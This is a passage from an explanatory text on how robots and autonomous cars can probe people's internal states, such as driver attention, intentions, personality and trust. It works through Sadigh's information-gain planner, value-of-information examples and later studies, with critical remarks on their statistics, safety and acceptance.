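The last factor is the difficult one. It is the change in the driver's best response when the robot's plan changes slightly, and there is no formula for u_H* to differentiate. But at the best response, the driver can't gain by making a small change, so the slope of their reward is zero:

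∂R_H/∂u_H = 0 when u_H = u_H*

This must still hold after the robot changes its plan and the driver adjusts. Differentiating both sides with respect to u_R gives:

(∂²R_H/∂u_H²) (∂u_H*/∂u_R) + ∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R = 0

Rearranging gives the derivative the robot needs:

∂u_H*/∂u_R = −(∂²R_H/∂u_H²)⁻¹ (∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R)

Mathematicians call this implicit differentiation. The robot still has to find the driver's best response to its current plan, but it can then calculate how that response would shift if the plan changed, without solving the driver's problem again for every adjustment.

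For example, suppose a driver is following the robot car. The driver wants to travel at a speed of 1, but also to match the robot's speed to avoid hitting it. Their reward is −(u_H − 1)² − c(u_H − u_R)², where u_H and u_R are now the two speeds and c is how much the driver cares about matching. The second derivatives are −2(1 + c) and 2c, so the formula gives ∂u_H*/∂u_R = c/(1 + c).

| Robot's speed | Driver's best speed, c = 3 | Driver's best speed, c = 1/3 |
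|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

A driver with c = 3 slows by 0.75 for every 1 the robot slows, and a driver with c = 1/3 slows by only 0.25. While the robot keeps to a speed of 1, both drivers have the same best speed. The harder the robot brakes, the more their best speeds differ, and the probing method uses this difference.

The derivation requires a smooth reward function and no hard limits on the driver's actions, so the group represented limits on steering and acceleration as penalties. They searched for the robot's plan with L-BFGS, a standard gradient-based method. It finds the best plan near its starting guess, which may not be the best plan overall.

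Since plans go out of date quickly, the robot carries out only the first action, observes the result, and makes a new plan for the next N steps. Engineers call this model predictive control. It fits poorly with the driver model, which assumes that the driver knows all N steps of the robot's plan, even though the robot may abandon that plan after one step. Sadigh defends the assumption by arguing that people can extrapolate a car's movement over such a short time.

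### Testing the response model with ten drivers

The researchers tested the model with ten people, who drove a simulated car with a steering wheel and pedals while watching the road from above. In the control condition, the robot's reward was similar to the learned driver's reward, so it tried to avoid collisions and keep up its speed. In the experimental condition, the reward also included an effect on the person, such as making them slow down, but did not specify how the robot should produce it.

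| Intended effect | What the robot did | Result compared with the control condition |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the person down | Merged in front of them | Lower squared speed (F(1, 160) = 228.54, p < 0.0001) |
| Make them move left or right | Blocked two lanes, leaving a third open | Further left (p < 0.0001) or further right (p < 0.001) |
| Let them cross an intersection first | Backed up slightly | More people went first (χ² = 106.41, p < 0.0001) |

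Backing up makes it safer for the other driver to cross, so their best response changes from waiting to going. The planner contained no model of communication, even though the move looks like a polite signal.

The drivers moved in the intended direction each time, although they didn't match the model's predictions exactly. This is encouraging because, for at least nine of the ten drivers, the weights came from someone else. It is weaker evidence for the best-response model in particular, because almost any reasonable theory of driving predicts that people will brake when a car cuts in front of them, and the study didn't test another model of how people react.

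The p-values also warrant some caution. With ten people and two conditions, averaging each person's data within each condition would leave 9 degrees of freedom for error, but the first result has 160. The analysis must therefore have used many observations from each person, and these may not have been independent.

### Rewarding the robot for learning

A single set of weights can't describe everyone, since some drivers won't brake when a car merges in front of them.

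In their probing study, presented later in 2016, Sadigh and colleagues therefore gave each kind of driver a separate reward function, R_H^φ. The robot updates b(φ) by Bayes' rule as before, with R_H^φ replacing the Q-value in the noisy rationality formula. The driver responds to the robot's action, u_R, so the robot can influence how informative the response will be.

Since they couldn't solve the full POMDP, the researchers added a direct reward for learning:

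r_R = H(b_t) − H(b_(t+1)) + λ · r_goal(x_t, u_R, u_H, b_t)

H(b) is the entropy of the robot's estimate. The difference between the first two terms is the information gain, which is how much the robot's uncertainty falls in one step. r_goal is the ordinary driving reward, including the penalty for getting too close to other cars. λ sets the weight of r_goal, and the researchers chose its value by experiment. In the dissertation, λ multiplies the information gain instead, so a higher value there means more probing rather than less.

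The total information gain over a plan of N steps is H(b_0) − H(b_N), because the entropy at the end of each step cancels with the entropy at the start of the next. The robot can't change its current uncertainty, so this part of the reward favours the plan that will leave it least uncertain at the end.

At each time step, the robot does the following:

1. For each kind of driver, it calculates the best response to a possible plan.
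2. It works out what its estimate would be after seeing each response.
3. It averages the resulting rewards, weighting each kind of driver by its current probability.
4. It uses the implicit derivative for each kind of driver to improve the plan, and repeats steps 1 to 3 until it finds no further improvement.
5. It carries out the first action, observes the driver, updates its estimate and plans again.

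With two kinds of driver, the robot has to solve two driver problems for each plan it considers, so the method is practical only for a few driving styles.

### One nudge

Suppose the robot is beside another car and initially assigns equal probability to the driver being attentive or distracted. The driver can brake or carry on. To keep the arithmetic simple, β is 1.

If the robot stays in its lane, neither kind of driver has a reason to brake. If braking is worth 3 less than carrying on for both kinds, noisy rationality gives each a 0.05 probability of braking. Whatever the driver does, either kind was equally likely to do it, so the robot's estimate stays at 0.50 even after several minutes of watching.

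Now the robot moves slightly towards the other car's lane. For an attentive driver, braking becomes worth 2 more than carrying on, so the probability of braking is 0.88. For a distracted driver, braking is still worth 1 less, so the probability is 0.27. The table shows what the robot would conclude from each reaction.

| Reaction | Probability if attentive | Probability if distracted | Overall probability | New estimate for "attentive" | Entropy afterwards |
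|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.575 | 0.77 | 0.545 |
| Carries on | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.425 | 0.14 | 0.407 |

The entropy before the nudge is log 2, or 0.693 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms). The expected entropy afterwards is 0.575 × 0.545 + 0.425 × 0.407 = 0.486 nats. The expected information gain is therefore 0.21 nats, or about 30 percent of the robot's initial uncertainty.

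This is an average over drivers, and a nudge can mislead the robot in a particular case. In this example, 12 percent of attentive drivers carry on despite the nudge, and the robot would then be 86 percent sure that they were distracted. Mistaking a distracted driver for an attentive one is more dangerous. Distracted drivers sometimes brake too, and they make up 23 percent of those who brake, so the robot should not merge on the evidence of one touch of the brakes.

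The value of a nudge also depends on the robot's current estimate of the driver's state. If the robot already assigns a 95 percent probability to the driver being attentive, the same nudge has an expected gain of only 0.05 nats. The incentive to keep probing therefore shrinks as the estimate improves, so nobody has to program a rule for when to stop.

The 2016 planner simplifies this calculation. It uses noisy rationality to interpret what a driver has done, but when it looks ahead, it assumes that each kind of driver will make their best response without error. In the example, it would consider an attentive driver who brakes and a distracted one who carries on, and ignore the two less likely combinations. This gives an expected gain of 0.22 nats instead of the correct 0.21. The simplification is less accurate when people are less predictable. If attentive drivers braked 60 percent of the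 time and distracted drivers 10 percent, it would give 0.18 nats instead of the correct 0.15.

### Three driving situations

Sadigh and colleagues first tested the method with simulated drivers in three situations. In each, they compared a robot that probes with one that uses passive estimation.

- *Beside another car on a highway.* The passive robot stays in its lane. The probing robot moves towards the other car's lane. An attentive driver slows down to let it in or speeds up to get past, while a distracted driver keeps going at the same speed.
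- *In front of another car on a highway.* The passive robot drives straight on. The probing robot brakes slightly. An attentive driver slows down too, while a distracted driver gets closer.
- *At an intersection.* The passive robot stays where it is. The probing robot inches forward. An attentive driver slows down, and a distracted one doesn't.

The probing robot's estimate was more accurate in every case, and passive estimation sometimes misclassified drivers. However, the simulated drivers behaved exactly as the robot's two models predicted, so the results show that the planner can find actions that distinguish between the models, but not that the models describe people.

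The comparison also favours probing because the passive robot's reward covered only collision avoidance, so it had no reason to do anything the other driver would react to. A real car usually has a destination, and if it needed to change lanes to get there, it would have to move towards the other car at some point. The driver's reaction would then be informative even if the robot had no reward for learning. The researchers could have tested this by giving the passive robot a lane change to complete. Their results show the advantage of probing over hardly interacting at all, which is probably larger than its advantage over ordinary goal-directed driving.

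### Eight drivers and a phone game

The researchers then tried the same three situations with eight people aged 21 to 26, each with at least two years of driving experience. Everyone drove with both the passive robot and the probing robot, once with each robot while paying attention and once while playing a game on a phone. The order of these four conditions varied between participants. Throughout each drive, the researchers recorded the probability that the robot assigned to the driver being attentive.

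On average, the robots put the probability that a driver was attentive at 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones. These figures combine the passive and probing robots, so they show only that the robots could tell the two groups apart to some extent. The probing robot's estimates were higher than the passive robot's for attentive drivers and lower for distracted ones. The paper plots each robot's averages over time but doesn't give figures for them, so it is hard to judge how much probing helped.

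The difference came from how drivers responded to the probing robot. In the recordings, attentive drivers left a larger gap when it moved in or braked, and they tended to slow down at the intersection instead of crossing. Distracted drivers stayed closer. With the passive robot, the two groups drove in much the same way.

In the recordings, the robot also reacted to what it learned. If the driver seemed distracted, the robot went back to its own lane, braked less, or stopped at the intersection and backed up. The robot recalculates its plan at every step, so what begins as a test can turn into a merge or a retreat.

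Eight people is a very small sample, and the statistics look too strong for it. The comparison between attentive and distracted drivers has an F value of 3,080.3, with no degrees of freedom given. If the analysis used one average for each person in each state, that F value would mean that the difference of 0.32 had a standard deviation of only about 0.016 between people. It is hard to believe that eight people playing a phone game would be so alike.

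A more likely explanation is that the analysis counted each time step as a separate observation, which fits its use of time as a covariate. But the robot calculates each estimate from the one before, so a hundred values from one drive are far from a hundred independent observations. If the analysis treated them as independent, the reported p-values of less than 0.0001 mean very little. The plotted averages are better evidence, and they favoured probing in all three situations. A new analysis with one value per person and condition would settle the matter.

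### What the two models of drivers leave out

The robot had to choose between only two values of φ, so it had no separate category for an attentive driver who refuses to give way, and such a driver may behave much like a distracted one. This may not matter when the robot is deciding whether to merge, since it should stay back in both cases. It would matter if the robot expected the driver not to notice it when the driver was accelerating to close the gap.

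The distracted model also has limited realism, because for this study Sadigh and colleagues lowered the collision-avoidance weights themselves instead of fitting a model to people who were actually distracted. They do describe how a designer could learn a reward function for each φ from people whose internal state is known.

The model also assumes that every driver knows the robot's plan in advance. Its distracted driver is therefore someone who foresees the nudge perfectly and doesn't much mind a collision. A real driver looking at a phone is more likely to notice the nudge late and then brake hard. A robot using this model might interpret this as evidence of attention, although the delay suggests distraction.

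The instructions in the user study may have hidden some of these problems. The researchers told people in the attentive condition to watch the road and avoid collisions, and the two models differ in collision avoidance. Drivers without such instructions might be harder to classify.

These limitations don't make the general method wrong, since planning for information gain would work the same way with more values of φ or with a model that included reaction times. The study is good evidence that a robot can find informative movements automatically and that attentive and distracted people react to them in visibly different ways. It is much weaker evidence that these two models would identify distraction on a real road.

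### Limits acknowledged by the researchers

Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge some of these problems in discussing the study's limits. They note that a reward function for each kind of driver may be hard to obtain and may be inaccurate. They also needed a better way to balance probing with progress, and their planner was not quite fast enough to run in real time. A driver's internal state might also change during the interaction, for example if a robot's probing makes a defensive driver more aggressive. The researchers had not tested whether people would accept being probed.

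Safety is a more immediate problem. The researchers kept the ordinary driving reward partly so that the robot would avoid collisions while probing. But the penalty for getting too close is only one term in a sum, so a large enough gain in another term can outweigh it. Sadigh reports in the dissertation that the driving reward sometimes wasn't enough in their experiments, and the robot got dangerously close to the other car or even hit it. It also sometimes left the road or swerved from side to side in its lane. The cars were simulated, so nobody was at risk, but a method for real roads would need a safety limit that the robot can't exceed, however much information it would gain.

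The response model also covers only one human driver at a time, and Sadigh writes that it isn't clear how to formulate the problem when several drivers are reacting to the robot and to one another. The robot plans for the driver's most likely response rather than the full range of possible responses, but if it relies on a driver braking, it should account for the chance that they won't.

### The 2018 version

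Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) combined the two studies in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*. They set out the full game between the robot and the driver, explained each assumption that makes it manageable, and added three sets of experiments. One examined how the robot's behaviour changes with the cars' starting positions. Another measured whether probing improves the robot's own driving reward as well as its estimate, and they report that it does make the robot more efficient. The 2016 study had measured only the accuracy of the estimate, but a more accurate estimate is of little use if the robot loses too much time getting it.

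The third addition extended probing from driving style to intentions. Sadigh gives an example in which another driver may or may not want to move into the robot's lane. Each possible intention is a separate value of φ, with a reward for reaching one goal and none for the others. If the robot drives alongside, both kinds of driver may behave similarly for some time, since even someone who wants to merge has to wait for space. The probing robot slows down and shifts slightly away, which gives a driver who wants to merge a reason to start. A driver who doesn't want to merge can carry on as before.

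In the simulation, the driver finished merging sooner when the robot probed, although the robot was not rewarded for helping. The example also shows that a probe doesn't have to apply pressure. Making room can be as informative as cutting in, as long as people with different intentions would respond to it differently.

Later work has kept parts of this approach. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents*, a 2023 study of simulated driving, still assumes that a person's driving style doesn't change during the interaction. In *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, Feng (2026) considers automated vehicles that can also ask their own drivers questions and explain manoeuvres. Feng argues that the way the vehicle elicits what it observes partly determines how far earlier findings on attention and trust still apply.

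## When probing is worth its cost

The 2016 planner rewarded the car for reducing its uncertainty about a driver. But learning about someone helps a robot only if the information could change what the robot does, and even a very informative probe may not affect the robot's actions.

Suppose a robot car is deciding whether to merge beside another driver. Merging is worth 5 if the driver is attentive and −20 if the driver is distracted, while waiting is worth 0. If b is the robot's probability that the driver is attentive, the expected value of merging is 5b − 20(1 − b) = 25b − 20, so the robot should merge only if b is above 0.80. Here b starts at 0.50, and the robot can nudge towards the other lane. As in the earlier example, an attentive driver brakes in response with probability 0.88 and a distracted one with probability 0.27.

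| What the driver does | Probability | New estimate for "attentive" | Value of merging | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One nudge: brakes | 0.57 | 0.77 | −0.9 | Wait |
| One nudge: carries on | 0.43 | 0.14 | −16.5 | Wait |
| Two nudges: brakes both times | 0.42 | 0.91 | 2.9 | Merge |
| Two nudges: brakes once | 0.30 | 0.35 | −11.3 | Wait |
| Two nudges: never brakes | 0.27 | 0.03 | −19.4 | Wait |

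A single nudge reduces the robot's uncertainty but has no value by itself, because the robot waits however the driver responds. With two nudges, the driver brakes both times with probability 0.42, and merging is then worth 2.9. The pair is worth 0.42 × 2.9, or about 1.2, before subtracting the penalty for nudging.

Decision theorists call this the value of information:

value = Σ P(u_H) V(b′) − V(b)

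V(b) is the expected reward of the best choice under estimate b, and b′ is the estimate after the driver's reaction, u_H. The sum runs over all possible reactions. If the robot's model is right, the value can't be negative, because the robot could always ignore what it learned. But it is zero unless at least one reaction would change the robot's choice.

The robot can decide whether to make the second nudge after seeing how the driver responds to the first. If the driver carries on after the first, braking at the second would only bring the estimate to 0.35, so the robot may as well stop. With this rule, the robot makes 1.57 nudges on average, and probing is worthwhile if the cost per nudge is below about 0.77. If the robot always made two nudges, the cost per nudge would have to be below 0.61.

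Information gain is a poor guide to these choices. The table shows what one more nudge offers at three different estimates.

| Current estimate for "attentive" | Information gain (nats) | Value of one nudge, if the robot then decides |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 0.77 | 0.16 | 2.1 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

The nudge that gives the robot the most information has no value by itself. At 0.95, the robot already plans to merge, but a nudge has some value because the robot would wait instead if the driver carried on.

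These figures treat the driver's two reactions as independent evidence, so they are too optimistic if something else, such as a slow car ahead, made the driver brake both times.

### What knowing the drivers is worth

A robot that knew the driver's state would merge half the time and earn 5, so probing could be worth at most 2.5 in this example. Researchers can measure this kind of upper limit in a simulation by giving one planner complete information about the other drivers. Sunberg, Ho and Kochenderfer (2017) did this in *The Value of Inferring the Internal State of Traffic Participants* for a car that had to cross from the rightmost to the leftmost lane of a four-lane freeway.

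Eight numbers described each simulated driver, including preferred speed, preferred gap and politeness. The all-knowing planner had these numbers, while a baseline planner treated everyone as an average driver. The researchers measured how long the car took and how often it made any vehicle brake hard.

When the eight traits were unrelated to one another, knowing them made a large difference. If both planners were allowed an average of 0.5 hard brakes per run, the one that knew all the traits reached the lane 9.0 seconds (50 percent) sooner. If both had to finish in 10 seconds on average, it caused 0.40 (50 percent) fewer hard brakes per run.

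A POMDP planner that had to estimate the drivers' traits closed about half of the gap to the all-knowing planner, and one that relied on the single most likely set of traits hardly beat the baseline. The simulated drivers spent most of their time near their preferred speed, which made that trait easy to estimate but gave little evidence of how they would react to the car. When all eight traits followed from a single level of aggressiveness, both planners could infer the other traits from a driver's speed, and they closed the gap completely.

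*Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States* (Sunberg and Kochenderfer, 2020) compared more planners on a similar task. The car now had to reach the far lane within a kilometre. A run counted as unsafe if any vehicle braked hard or travelled unusually slowly.

| Planner | What it assumes about other drivers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average driver | Everyone has average traits | Often reached the lane, with many unsafe runs |
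| No learning | Traits change at random at every step | Very safe at best, but never succeeded in more than 80 percent of runs |
| Single estimate | The mean of the robot's current estimate is correct | Usually better than the two above, but overconfident |
| QMDP | Traits will become known after one step | Better than the single estimate |
| POMDP search | The robot will remain unsure and keep learning | As good as QMDP or better |

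The researchers tested each planner with five weights on safety, using 5,000 simulated runs per weight, so their conclusions don't depend on one view of how much safety matters. Compared with the first two planners, POMDP search typically halved the rate of unsafe runs or raised the success rate by 50 percent.

The QMDP result is the most relevant to probing because QMDP assigns no value to gathering information, yet it often performed nearly as well as the full POMDP search. Sunberg and Kochenderfer explain that the car didn't need to sacrifice reward to gather information in order to reach its lane. POMDP search had a clear advantage when the traits were unrelated, but this may come partly from caution, since QMDP also underestimates how long uncertainty will last. The study didn't measure the effects of probing and caution separately. On this evidence, most of the benefit comes from estimating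 what drivers are like and allowing for the remaining uncertainty, and deliberate probing adds little.

The simulated drivers had fixed intentions and followed the same traffic models that the planners used to predict them. The planners' performance fell when drivers varied more than assumed but hardly suffered when they varied less, so Sunberg and Kochenderfer recommend starting with a wide range of possible drivers.

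Later work has applied this kind of planning to much larger groups. In *Beyond Fixed Goal Delivery*, Gupta, Aladum and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot trying to meet a moving person among up to 200 pedestrians whose destinations it had to infer. The planner considers only the nearest pedestrians in detail and has no separate reward for learning about them.

### Paying only for useful information

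The 2016 method needs a hand-set weight to balance information gain against the robot's other rewards. Geary, Gouk and Ramamoorthy (2022) explain in *Active Altruism Learning and Information Sufficiency for Autonomous Driving* that the robot has no reason to explore if this weight is too low, and may choose informative but dangerous actions if it is too high. The right weight also depends on the scale of the rewards, because information gain is in nats and the other rewards are in whatever units the designer picked.

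Their alternative is expected reward gain, a bonus based on how much the robot's expected rewards would change:

J = λ |F(b′) − F(b)|

F(b) is the sum of the expected rewards of all the robot's available actions under estimate b. Because J and the ordinary reward are in the same units, the choice of λ should matter less.

The model's hidden state is the other driver's altruism, α, which runs from 0 for a driver who cares only about their own reward to 1 for one who cares only about the robot's. The robot initially considers every value equally likely. In one example, the robot can choose among three actions. The last three columns show each action's score without a bonus and with each kind of bonus, using λ = 1.

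| Action | Robot's reward | No bonus | Information gain | Expected reward gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 3 if α is above 0.47, otherwise −5 | −0.73 | −0.04 | 3.96 |
| Nudge | 1 if α is above 0.33, otherwise −1 | 0.33 | 0.97 | 4.07 |
| Safe | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With information gain, the robot still prefers the safe action, so it learns nothing about the driver. With expected reward gain, it chooses the nudge. It would also choose the nudge with information gain if the weight λ were between about 2.6 and 20, but with a higher weight it would choose the risky action. A hand-set weight can therefore work, but the suitable range depends on the rewards.

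Geary and colleagues also want the bonus to shrink once the robot knows enough to choose the most rewarding action, which they call information sufficiency. In a second example, the robot tries an action that could earn 5, and the driver's response shows that it will always earn 5. A less rewarding action could still narrow down α, so that action's information gain rises from 0.45 to 0.60, but its expected reward gain falls from 1.25 to 0.41.

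This is an improvement, but expected reward gain is not the value of information, because it counts changes in the expected rewards of actions the robot would not choose. In the second example, no action can earn more than 5, so further exploration has no value, but the bonus is still 0.41.

The first example has a similar problem. Even if the driver responds well to the nudge, the risky action's expected reward rises to only 1.4, so the safe action remains the better choice for a single decision. The nudge is worthwhile only if the robot then tries the risky action and has enough time left to benefit. With these rewards, that requires at least five more decisions involving the same driver. Two cars travelling side by side for a while may interact that many times, but it seems a lot for one lane change.

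### Planning to learn

A robot doesn't need a bonus for gathering information if its planner can predict how its estimate will change and what it will do differently as a result. Control theorists have called this dual control since 1960, because each action both moves a system and reveals something about it. *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction* (Hu and Fisac, 2022) distinguishes explicit dual control, which adds a reward for information, from implicit dual control, which tries to solve the original decision problem. With an exact solution, the robot would probe only to the extent that probing improves its expected performance.

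Because the exact solution is too hard to compute, Hu and Fisac approximate it with a scenario tree:

1. The planner starts from the current situation and estimate, with a tentative action for the robot.
2. It creates a branch for each of a small number of sampled possibilities, which cover the person's internal state, their reaction and random disturbances.
3. In each branch, it calculates where everyone would be and what the robot's new estimate would be.
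4. It gives each branch its own next robot action, since the robot will have seen something different in each, and then branches again.
5. After a few steps it stops branching and extends each path to the end of the plan without further learning.
6. It adjusts all the actions together to minimise the average cost over the tree. The robot carries out the first action and then makes a new plan.

If people would react differently to the robot's first action, the robot can use each person's reaction to choose later actions that suit them better, which lowers the average cost. This is the only value information has in the tree.

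In the merging example, a tree that allows for learning from only one reaction would give the nudge no value, because the robot would wait in both branches. With two learning steps, the planner would find the gain of 1.2. But the tree grows exponentially with the number of learning steps, so a practical planner can miss probes whose benefit appears only after several steps.

Hu and Fisac tested their method with a simulated car overtaking a driver, who could be distracted to any degree and preferred either the left or the right lane. They compared it with a planner that used an information-gain bonus, whose weight they tuned, and with three planners that don't choose actions in order to learn about the driver. All five estimated the driver's state in the same way. Hu and Fisac tried each planner with a range of settings and ran 100 trials per setting.

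The implicit method kept its collision rate below 15 percent at every setting. The information-gain planner also had low collision rates, but its driving costs were consistently higher. In one trial, the implicit method moved the car up the middle of the road, which helped reveal the driver's preferred lane. When that preference later changed, the car turned sharply and avoided a collision. All three planners that didn't plan to learn crashed in the same situation. In another trial, the implicit method overtook the driver in 6 seconds, while one of these planners stayed behind for the full 10 seconds because it didn't predict that the driver would make room.

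These results support planning to learn over adding a bonus, but only in simulation, where the researchers generated the drivers' behaviour with the same game-solving method that the planner used to predict it. The planner tested in 2022 was too slow for a real car. Computing each action took an average of 0.48 seconds with one person and 4.0 seconds with three, but the car needed a new action every 0.2 seconds. The information-gain planner took about as long, so the implicit method's better driving did not require more computation.

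### Letting people reveal their goals

Probing is also more likely to be worthwhile if it takes almost no extra effort. In a shared kitchen, for example, a robot might be able to do something useful while leaving the person to make the choice that reveals their goal. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) use this idea in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* to infer goals without the questions used in BALI.

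One approach is to look for critical decision points, where different goals call for different next actions. Suppose a person is making either a salad or a stew, and both recipes need kale. The robot can finish gathering the shared ingredients, which is useful for either dish. The person's next step is then to put the kale in a bowl for the salad or a pan for the stew, which reveals their goal.

The basic method measures how revealing a situation is by predicting the person's next action under each goal and adding up the differences between every pair of predictions. If the total exceeds a threshold, the situation is a critical decision point. For the cooking task, the planner looks four actions ahead and considers only the five most likely actions at each step. It favours sequences that suit many recipes and would change the robot's estimate. The designers still set the weights on these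 two aims by experiment.

In simulation, the robot and a person took turns preparing 30 different meals, which needed an average of 18.7 steps. The table shows how many extra steps each method added.

| Method | Extra steps |
|---|---|
| Critical decision points, using all earlier actions | 0.70 |
| Information-gain maximisation | 7.02 |
| Critical decision points, ignoring earlier actions | 9.46 |
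| Bayesian Delegation, which doesn't try to reveal the goal | 11.0 |

The full method did far better than information-gain maximisation, but it is less clear why. The version that ignored earlier actions also looked for critical decision points but did worse than information-gain maximisation, so looking for situations where goals call for different actions is not enough by itself.

The two leading methods also had different task rewards. The information-gain planner was rewarded for helping with whichever recipe currently seemed most likely, which encouraged it to commit early. For example, it fetched an onion while helping with a smoothie. The full method favoured actions that suited many recipes. An information-gain planner with the same preference might have done much better, so the comparison doesn't show that using information gain caused the worse results. When Ghose and colleagues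 removed either the preference for widely useful actions or the reward for changing the estimate, their own method got worse.

The simulated cooks followed the same recipe models that the researchers used to train the robot's goal predictor. The researchers also tried the methods on a real robot with two meals, but one researcher played the cook. Their method added one step for the first meal and three for the second, while the other methods added between seven and ten.

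They also applied the idea to hide-and-seek, where the person has a reason to conceal their plan. The robot lets the hider see it, so that they flee towards a place where their possible routes separate. It then moves out of sight and watches which route they take. In tests with real robots, this method caught the hider in an average of 27 steps, 39 fewer than exploring at random and 24 fewer than simply chasing them. A researcher controlled the hider and followed a route already on the robot's list, so these tests are weak evidence of how well the method would work against someone with a plan of their own.

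### Probing a group

The 2016 method runs a separate calculation for each kind of driver, which is impractical in a crowd. *Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering* (Ji, Pan and colleagues, 2025) replaces this calculation with a neural network that predicts how people with different personalities will walk. The hidden state is a set of three personality scores from the psychologist Hans Eysenck's model. The robot samples many possible paths and predicts how much it would learn about each person nearby. It adds up these information gains and balances the total against avoiding collisions and exploring the area.

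The robot tends to approach people it has little information about. Planning takes 0.075 seconds for one person, compared with about 0.3 seconds with the 2016 method, and 0.463 seconds for 30 people.

On average in simulation, probing reduced the robot's uncertainty about people's personalities by 79.9 percent, but reduced the error in its estimates by only 29.2 percent. With five people walking around a ring, its uncertainty fell almost to zero (0.003), but its average squared error was still 2.20, compared with 2.83 without probing. Some of this error may be unavoidable, because the robot chooses between a limited number of representative personalities. But a robot that used its remaining uncertainty to estimate its error would be far too confident.

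Probing helped most when there were few people in the ring. With 100 people, the probing robot's error was only 13 percent lower than that of the robot that didn't probe. People in a dense crowd constantly have to react to one another, so the robot can learn about them just by watching. This fits the freeway results, where ordinary driving revealed most of what the car needed to know.

Ji and colleagues then tested the method with 20 people, who each controlled one figure in a computer game without being told that a robot might be present. The robot's estimates correlated with the results of a personality questionnaire (r = 0.47). It correctly classified 70 percent of participants as active or shy, compared with the 55 percent it would have got right by always guessing the more common type. The experiment didn't include a robot that only watched, so we can't tell how much of this accuracy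 came from probing.

The same 20 people also watched videos of simulated crowds and tried to identify the personalities of highlighted figures. They were right 81.5 percent of the time when a robot in the crowd probed and 63.9 percent when it didn't. This is better evidence that probing draws out revealing behaviour, although the people in the crowds were simulated. The studies measured how well the robot or a human observer could judge personality. They didn't test whether the robot could use that knowledge to make better decisions, so they don't show whether the information was worth the disturbance.

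### Safety and acceptance

A probe has to be safe even if the other person is distracted, because the robot doesn't yet know whether they are. In the merging example, if each nudge had a 4 percent chance of causing a loss of 20, the same as a bad merge, the expected loss would outweigh the value of the information. A real collision would cause a far larger loss.

One option is to rule out dangerous actions before the planner compares rewards. In the freeway simulations, the car could choose only actions that would still let it stop if the vehicle ahead braked as hard as physically possible. The researchers expected a real car to have a similar low-level safety system.

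Hu and Fisac describe three ways to add safety to their planner:

- A shield overrides the planner when necessary to keep the robot safe. It considers everything the person could physically do, so it doesn't rely on the model of what they are likely to do.
- A probability limit rejects plans if the predicted chance of failure is too high. It is only as reliable as the predictions.
- A penalty makes unsafe plans expensive but still allows them.

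The experiments used the penalty, which helps explain why there were any collisions. A shield would give much stronger protection, but it could also prevent some informative actions.

Probing can inconvenience other people even when collisions are prevented. In the merging example, the driver brakes after the first nudge in 57 percent of encounters. In about 15 percent of all encounters, they brake for the first nudge but not the second, so the robot slows them down and then doesn't merge. A planner only accounts for this inconvenience if its reward function includes it. The freeway studies partly included it by penalising the car for making any vehicle brake hard.

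Ji and colleagues provide some evidence on whether people accept probing. They asked the 20 people in their game whether any other figure, including the robot, had behaved unacceptably. Eighty percent said no, and the rest may have been objecting to a figure other than the robot. The researchers' conclusion that the robot can keep people comfortable while still making accurate estimates is too strong, because they had made the robot less eager to interact for this study and the participants were moving dots on a screen. People in a real car or corridor might react differently, especially if they knew the robot was testing them.

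People might also object to what the robot learns. Most drivers would probably accept a car checking whether they have noticed it, but a robot that estimates the personality of everyone it passes is more intrusive. Ji and colleagues suggest storing only the proportion of each personality type in the crowd. The robot would then keep no individual estimates, but it would still have to assess each person first, whether or not they had agreed.

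## People who adapt to the robot

A driver who brakes the first time a robot car edges into their lane may accelerate the tenth time, having learned what the car is about to do. Most of the methods described so far would miss this change because they treat the internal state, φ, as fixed. To allow for it, the robot needs a transition model:

P(φ′ | φ, x, u_R, u_H)

This is the probability that a person's internal state changes from φ to φ′, given the situation x and the actions that the robot and the person have just taken. The robot then revises its estimate in two stages:

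1. Predict how the person may have changed: b⁻(φ′) = Σ P(φ′ | φ, x, u_R, u_H) b(φ)
2. Update the prediction with the person's next action: b′(φ′) ∝ b⁻(φ′) P(u_H′ | x′, φ′)

Here x′ is the new situation and u_H′ is the person's action in it. The update is Bayes' rule, as before. The earlier calculation for someone who might switch cups also had a prediction stage, but in that calculation the chance of a switch didn't depend on the robot.

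Suppose a robot is clearing bottles and a wine glass from a table, and a person can stop it at any time. The person's trust in the robot is equally likely to be high or low. The person always lets the robot take a bottle, but lets it take the glass 80 percent of the time if trust is high and 20 percent if trust is low. Each time the robot succeeds, a person with low trust has a 40 percent chance of moving to high trust.

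If the robot reaches for the glass first, the person lets it continue with probability 0.50, and their reaction moves the estimated probability of high trust to 0.80 or 0.20. If the robot takes a bottle first, the reaction provides no information about trust, but the prediction stage still raises the estimate from 0.50 to 0.70. After three bottles the estimate is 0.89, and the person would let the robot take the glass with probability 0.74. The robot has made the person more likely to cooperate without learning how much they trusted it at the start.

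A POMDP planner can weigh both effects, because φ is part of the state, which the robot's actions can change. A bonus for information gain is less suitable. In this example, the robot's uncertainty falls from 0.69 to 0.34 nats over the three bottles, so the bonus would reward the robot for making people more alike as well as for finding out how they differ.

### Willingness to change plan

*Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation* (Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2016) considers a person and a robot carrying a table out of a room. They can turn the table either way, but it is better for the robot to face the door because its sensors can then detect the exit. The person doesn't know this and may prefer the other direction.

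In the model, each person has an adaptability, α, which is the probability that they switch to the robot's direction after a disagreement. A person's adaptability stays constant, but the direction they are trying to turn the table can change. The model also assumes that people have a bounded memory and judge what the robot is trying to do from only the last few steps. Without this assumption, the robot would have to plan for every possible history.

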